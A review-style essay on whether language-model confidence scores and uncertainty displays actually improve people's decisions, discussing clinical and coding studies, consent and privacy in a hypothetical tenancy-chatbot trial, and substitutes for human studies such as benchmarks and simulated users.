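Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested AI with professionals, but most didn't measure whether an uncertainty display improves decisions. The trial by Qazi and colleagues comes close, testing a "nudge" intended to stop physicians from accepting a language model's wrong advice. The registration of a trial with the same kind of nudge, *NCT07328815*, describes it as information about the model's overall accuracy plus a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Researchers compare physicians who see the advice with the nudge to physicians who see the advice alone. This design can show whether the nudge works, but not which part is responsible. It also has no control with uninformative colours, so it can't show whether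 physicians get better at choosing which advice to doubt or just become more cautious in general.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied citations, which readers may also take as a sign of reliability. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then with a model's answer and its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

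The physicians also judged whether the sources supported the model's answer. When their own answer was wrong and the model's was right, they switched to the model's answer in 77% of cases if they thought a source supported it, and in 34% if not. When their own answer was right and the model's was wrong, they kept theirs in 8 of 23 cases with apparent support, compared with 23 of 25 without it. A sign of reliability can therefore be useful on average but dangerous when it accompanies a wrong answer. However, the researchers didn't assign apparent support at random. Wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been more plausible, and physicians might have accepted many of them without any citations.

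Other clinical studies measured how people felt about the AI or whether they noticed uncertainty. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an imaging model's output with and without an uncertainty display. With the display, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and they worked about 15% faster, but these results don't show whether they caught more errors. ConfiDx is a language model trained to flag diagnoses based on incomplete evidence. According to *Uncertainty Aware LLM Enhances Explainable Diagnosis*, using ConfiDx improved clinicians' recognition of uncertainty by 10.7% and their explanations of it by 26%. Recognizing uncertainty benefits the patient only if the clinician then orders the right test.

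Two clinical benchmarks leave testing with clinicians to future work. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) found that language models often turn cautious wording in medical notes into definite statements, and a planned follow-up would test whether this changes clinicians' decisions. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares uncertainty methods across medical specialties and recommends that clinicians assess the flagged questions in future work. Large studies with specialists are possible, though. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues collected 2,020 assessments from radiologists in a randomized experiment on explanation formats (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*).

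Programmers need good warnings, but how to provide them is less clear. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are checkable statements about what a piece of code should do. They accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both cases. Poor explanations made them less accurate and more confident. *HiLDe* (2025) describes a coding tool that highlights uncertain choices and explains the alternatives. In deciding what to highlight, it considers whether an alternative would change the meaning of the code. Its design responds to earlier evidence that highlighting by token probability alone gave programmers no advantage.

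Legal evaluations are further from the tenant's decision. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tests agents on US legal research with questions that have objective answers. It leaves out client counselling, negotiation and judgment under uncertainty, and leaves for future work testing whether agents express doubt or hand over to a person when they should. A tenancy service therefore can't take a ready-made test from existing legal evaluations.

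### Privacy, consent and harm

Real tenancy questions can contain addresses, debts, illnesses and accusations against a named landlord. Deleting names may not be enough, because the remaining details can identify someone. But deleting every detail would remove the facts that decide the case, such as where the tenant lives. An adviser could instead replace identifying details with equivalent ones while keeping the question's vague wording and the order of its facts.

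The service should ask for separate permission to use a conversation in a study. People with the most sensitive problems may refuse, so the developer should count how many questions on each topic are excluded as a result. The developer can publish the method and the totals while keeping the questions private. When Li, Hagar and colleagues asked workshop participants about sharing internal data, some news organizations were willing to share it for research, but none agreed to release it for a public benchmark. Keeping the questions private also benefits the study, because they are less likely to end up in a model's training data.

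The way researchers record a study can discourage people from speaking openly. Li, Hagar and colleagues took notes instead of audio recordings so that journalists could talk without worrying about their employers' disclosure rules. Tenants may need similar protection if they fear their landlord could learn what they said.

Before participants consent, researchers should tell them that some of the chatbot's answers are wrong, even though they can't say which. After the study, researchers should give participants the correct answers. Otherwise, someone who took part in a study about deposits might remember a false deadline and rely on it a year later.

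A field trial needs stricter limits, because mistakes affect the participants' own lives. Researchers can't ethically show real tenants shuffled scores, and the group without the chatbot must still have access to ordinary advice. If 1,470 tenants in a control group each make one decision and lose 3 euros more than they would have with real scores, the group loses about 4,400 euros, which the researchers could repay, but they couldn't give a tenant back her home. An adviser should therefore review every eviction case in every group before the tenant acts, although the trial then can't measure how the score alone would affect evictions.

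## Cheaper substitutes for human studies, and when they can be trusted

A four-group study of the tenancy chatbot needs about 1,250 people. Paying each of them 10 euros would cost 12,500 euros, which a service might well spend before showing a confidence score to thousands of tenants. But for a researcher who is still developing a UQ method, comparing 50 versions would take 50 groups of about 310 people and cost 155,000 euros. With a benchmark, the researcher can compare all 50 overnight and repeat the test on the same questions after every change.

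Human studies also go out of date quickly. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) considered testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human participants in *Lost in Simulation*, but Anthropic had retired the model in October 2025. Findings about people probably last longer than findings about a model, because how someone reads "90%" may not depend much on which model produced the number.

Some uses of UQ involve no reader, such as when software uses a score to choose between several lines of reasoning. Devic and colleagues exclude these uses from their criticism and accept that lowering ECE or the Brier score may already help there.

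Devic and colleagues use the history of explainable AI to answer the argument that simple benchmarks lay the groundwork and realistic tests can come later. Researchers in that field, which tries to show people why a model produced an output, first concentrated on technical measures. They turned to users only after experiments found that explanations sometimes made people's results worse. Both fields promised to help users before testing whether they did. But researchers can check a confidence score against the correctness of the answer, while explanations usually have no comparable key. A score unrelated to correctness can't show people which answers to check, however it is displayed. Benchmarks can therefore do useful groundwork by eliminating bad scores, but they can't show that a good score helps anyone.

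Devic and colleagues reply that releasing a poor system can cost more than testing it, and they cite the Epic sepsis system. But tests on each hospital's past records could have revealed that system's poor predictions without any participants. The staff's loss of trust is a better argument for human studies, because it came from how hospitals introduced the system. Whether a study is worth its price depends mainly on how many people the system affects. If a bad display cost tenants an extra euro per decision, their losses would exceed the price of the 12,500-euro study after 12,500 decisions.

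### Five substitutes

Between a trivia benchmark and a full study there are several cheaper options, listed here roughly in order of cost:

| Substitute | What goes in | What comes out | What it assumes about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing benchmarks, filtered by task criteria | Public questions with answer keys | ECE, AUROC or average decision loss | They ask similar questions and follow the threshold rule |
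| Replay of logged questions | Users' recorded messages, a new model's answers and an expert's labels | The same metrics, for users' own wording | A different answer wouldn't have changed what they wrote next |
| Simulated readers | The model's text and a second model that plays the reader | Forecasts, or decisions to accept or reject | They interpret the text as the second model does |
| Recorded human decisions | Earlier participants' reactions to scores | Predicted decisions with a new method | They would react to the new scores as they did to the old ones |
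| Small user studies | A few dozen people and the real display | Decisions, timings and comments | The participants and their motives resemble those of users |

Filtering takes almost no effort but leaves little to test on, since only two of the 22 datasets in the audit met the first three criteria. Developers can also add existing datasets that the audited papers neglected. Devic and colleagues suggest ChaosNLI, which records many people's differing judgments of the same item, for testing uncertainty that no single label can resolve.

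Replaying real users' questions to a new chatbot preserves their spelling mistakes and omissions. It works best for the first message, because later messages respond to what the old chatbot said. For example, if the old chatbot asked a tenant where she lived and she replied "Berlin", her reply makes no sense when the new chatbot has asked a different question.

### How much better questions can fix

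*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) divides the assumptions behind a benchmark into two types. Task assumptions concern the conversations, such as who writes the questions and whether there is more than one turn. Researchers can test them by comparing benchmark conversations with real ones. Outcome assumptions concern what happens afterwards, such as whether the patient follows the advice, and testing them requires data on people's behaviour.

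Raman and colleagues write the difference between performance in use and on the benchmark as a sum, with one term for each assumption:

Performance in use − benchmark performance = Σ Γₐ

They estimated the terms from a 2026 randomized trial in which members of the public used language models to identify a medical condition:

| What the researchers measured | Correct | Drop, in percentage points |
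|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to a doctor's complete description | 95% | |
| The model's answer to one message in a patient's own words | 83% | 12 |
| The model's answer after a conversation with a patient | 64% | 19 |
| The patient's own answer after using the model | 34% | 30 |

Better benchmarks could therefore reveal about half of the 61-point drop, but explaining the rest would require behavioural experiments. Participants with a model did no better than participants without one.

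The last 30 points are the remainder after the other two steps, so they include anything the researchers didn't measure separately. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) attributes all 30, in its plain-language summary, to whether patients act correctly on what the model tells them. But patients may also have misread the answer or failed to pick the right condition from several. The trial also measured the choice between options such as self-care and going to hospital. That result dropped only from 56% to 44%, and the paper doesn't break down the drop. The even split between task and outcome may apply only to naming a condition, and Raman and colleagues themselves warn that the numbers may not generalize.

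They recommend that benchmark designers fill in a BenchmarkCard, which records who wrote the questions, whether each question is complete, how many turns there are, who makes the final decision and what counts as success. For a UQ test on TriviaQA, the card would record that quiz writers wrote complete, single-turn questions, that the model's answer was final and that success meant matching a key. A tenancy service could see from the card that none of these conditions holds for its users. Nobody has yet tested whether the cards improve decisions about releasing a model.

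Raman and colleagues also propose staged evaluation, in which developers test task assumptions first, then run behavioural studies only for the outcome assumptions that matter most and lack existing evidence. They argue that this keeps costs down because testing a task assumption takes only a few samples from real use. A few samples can reveal a large difference in wording, but they are too few to detect a small change in calibration.

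### Simulated readers

Researchers use simulated readers to try to test some outcome assumptions without human participants. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band and colleagues had Claude 2.0 read a paragraph written by another model and answer a related question from it. They told Claude to ignore its own knowledge, list the possible answers in the paragraph, and then give each a probability. They calculated ECE from the reader's probabilities instead of the writer's. This method can test a long text that contains phrases such as "I am fairly sure" but no overall confidence score.

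The paper proves a result that connects reader ECE to decisions. It applies to a person who either acts on the most probable answer or declines at a fixed loss. If the forecasts are calibrated, the confidence threshold implied by that person's losses serves them at least as well on average as any other threshold. The result assumes that people form the same forecasts as the simulated reader and have no other useful information, so it doesn't cover, for example, a tenant who also has photographs of the carpet.

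Training for linguistic calibration lowered reader ECE with both human readers and Claude, but the two agreed less closely on individual texts. For the two models that hedged, the correlation between people's confidence and Claude's was about 0.62, compared with 0.89 and 0.72 between one person and another. Even 0.62 may overstate the agreement, because the researchers dropped annotators who had started to disagree with Claude. Of 117 people who took a first test, 15 became annotators, and five of those were later dropped for this reason. The researchers could have mistaken an annotator who read "fairly sure" differently from Claude for a careless one.

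Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, used Mistral 7B as a simulated listener that accepts or rejects each answer. The listener's prior knowledge kept influencing its decisions, so the researchers removed the answer from the text and left only the surrounding wording. They then trained the speaking model on pairs of responses, ranking accepted right answers and rejected wrong answers equally at the top, rejected right answers below them, and accepted wrong answers last.

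They tested the result on the simulated listener and on five human annotators, leaving out questions whose answers the annotators knew:

| Measure | Simulated listener, before and after training | People, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers that were right | 56%, then 69% | 49%, then 64% |
| Right answers that the listener accepted | 76%, then 55% | 84%, then 81% |

The simulation predicted the benefit well, but it also predicted a large loss of right answers that hardly appeared among people. A developer who relied on the simulation might have rejected a useful method. However, the human test had only 37 right answers for each version, so chance could have hidden a drop of nearly 20 points.

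### Simulated users in conversation

A simulated user reads and writes messages, so it can stand in for a customer throughout a conversation. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) described direct comparisons with real people as still scarce, but several larger ones have appeared since.

Seshadri and colleagues used retail tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles a customer's request. Changing only the model that played the customer, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then had people play the customer in 18 tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. The levels were based on the agent's success rate with simulated customers, which ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With American participants the average was 4.8 points lower, at 45.2%, but the gap at each level averaged 15 points. The agent succeeded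 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulator, and only 39.0% of the time on those it had completed 60% of the time.

Some of that gap is a statistical artefact. The researchers used five simulated runs to set each task's difficulty level, and a task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five about a third of the time. New simulated runs would therefore also have produced some successes on the "impossible" tasks. This artefact can't easily explain why the average gap was 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English, since both groups had the same tasks.

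*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, which were more polite and gave more information at the start. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, repeating a smaller set of tasks with people, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. They couldn't test whether it does, because people talked to only one agent. The people were also playing roles from written instructions rather than trying to solve problems of their own.

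For UQ, the most worrying evidence concerns how simulators react to mistakes. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real WildChat conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. A simulator then wrote the next message. Real users disputed the reply 20.5% of the time after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, did so 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its reactions depended much more on whether the assistant was right:

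| Who replied, and to what | Disputed when the assistant was right | Disputed when the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real users, after a challenge | 19% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Luna, after a challenge | 21% | 49% |
| Real users, after an endorsement | 7% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Luna, after an endorsement | 16% | 58% |

A simulated tenant who knows the law would dispute a wrong deadline with or without a warning on the display. A test with such a simulator could therefore show little benefit from a warning that a real tenant would have needed.

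Showing Luna real replies from similar conversations brought its overall rate of disputes closer to people's, but it still didn't dispute challenges more than endorsements. A simulator can therefore match how often people do something without matching what makes them do it. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, responded to challenges much as people did but disputed far too often overall. Huang used language models to assign all the labels, and with one alternative judge the difference between Luna and real users nearly disappeared. None of these three studies varied a confidence score, so they don't show how well simulators would reproduce people's reactions to one.

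### Recorded decisions and small studies

Recorded decisions at least come from people, and they can be used to estimate how people would respond to a new method's scores. In the invented tenancy study, participants who saw real scores acted on 70% of the answers scored 90% and 10% of those scored 50%, at an average cost of 18 euros. Suppose a new, calibrated method gives 60 of every 100 answers a score of 90% and the other 40 a score of 40%. If people act on answers scored 40% as often as they did on those scored 50%, they will act on 42 answers from the first group and 4 from the second, and the average cost will fall to 17.40 euros.

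The calculation fails if people notice that the scores have changed, or if they had been reacting to the wording of the old answers. It also can't be used for a display that nobody has seen, such as highlighted words. Vodrahalli and colleagues designed exaggerated scores from recorded reactions, then reduced these risks by testing the scores on new participants.

A small study can find misunderstandings that logs don't record. If a quarter of tenants think "90%" means a 90% chance of winning at arbitration, a test with ten tenants has a 94% chance of including at least one of them. The same test can't measure a gain of 60 cents per decision. *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (2026) proposes using simulated users at a similar early stage of software design, to guide revisions before human studies.

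### Checking a substitute against people

Researchers can validate a substitute by evaluating many methods with both the substitute and a human study, then correlating the results. Devic and colleagues point to two precedents. ROUGE correlated with people's judgments of summaries, which gave researchers a reason to rely on it. BLEU, a translation metric, sometimes correlated poorly with human judgments, and researchers began to develop alternatives. Validation covers only the use researchers tested. A metric that works for summaries can fail at marking short answers, as ROUGE-L did in the deposit example.

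Devic and colleagues called for similar studies of ECE and the Brier score. The experiments by Kapoor, Villavicencio, Mei and their colleagues don't establish whether ECE, the Brier score or AUROC predicts how much a confidence score helps people, because they compared too few methods. Kapoor and colleagues also found too little difference in people's accuracy for any metric to predict.

Even a high correlation may not settle which method to choose. Here are invented results for six methods, with the saving measured against a constant score:

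| Method | AUROC | Saving per decision in a human study |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 3.40 euros |
| B | 0.80 | 4.00 euros |
| C | 0.72 | 2.60 euros |
| D | 0.66 | 1.70 euros |
| E | 0.60 | 1.00 euro |
| F | 0.54 | 0.30 euros |

The correlation is 0.98, even though A has the higher AUROC and B is better for users. Most of the correlation comes from the wide gap between good and bad methods, while researchers usually want to choose between good ones. They could reasonably use AUROC to drop D, E and F here, but not to choose between A and B.

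Separating A from B would also be difficult in a human study. If costs vary between decisions with a standard deviation of 9 euros, detecting the 60-cent difference with 80% power takes about 3,500 independent decisions per method. With eight decisions per person and the same correlation between a person's decisions as before, each method would need about 750 people. A developer without that budget could reasonably choose whichever method is cheaper to run.

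All six methods should score the same answers. If each method were tested on a different model, the better models might have both higher AUROC and more correct answers, and people would do better with them even if they ignored the scores. A correlation between AUROC and human performance would then be weak evidence of the scores' value.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they use surrogate endpoints, which are quicker measures that stand in for the outcomes patients care about. Raman and colleagues describe a 2026 trial in which health workers preferred notes written with a language model's help and reconsidered their diagnoses, but the model didn't improve their choice of which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. Ratings of a confidence display could mislead a developer in the same way.

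A validated substitute can also stop working when the model improves. With 70% of answers right and 100 euros at stake, a tenant who ignores the scores should check every answer. If a new model gets 90% right, she should act on every answer without checking. She would then use the scores to find the few answers she should still check, rather than the ones she can act on unchecked. Reactions recorded with the old model may not predict how people use the scores for this new purpose, so the developer would need at least a small new study before relying on them again.
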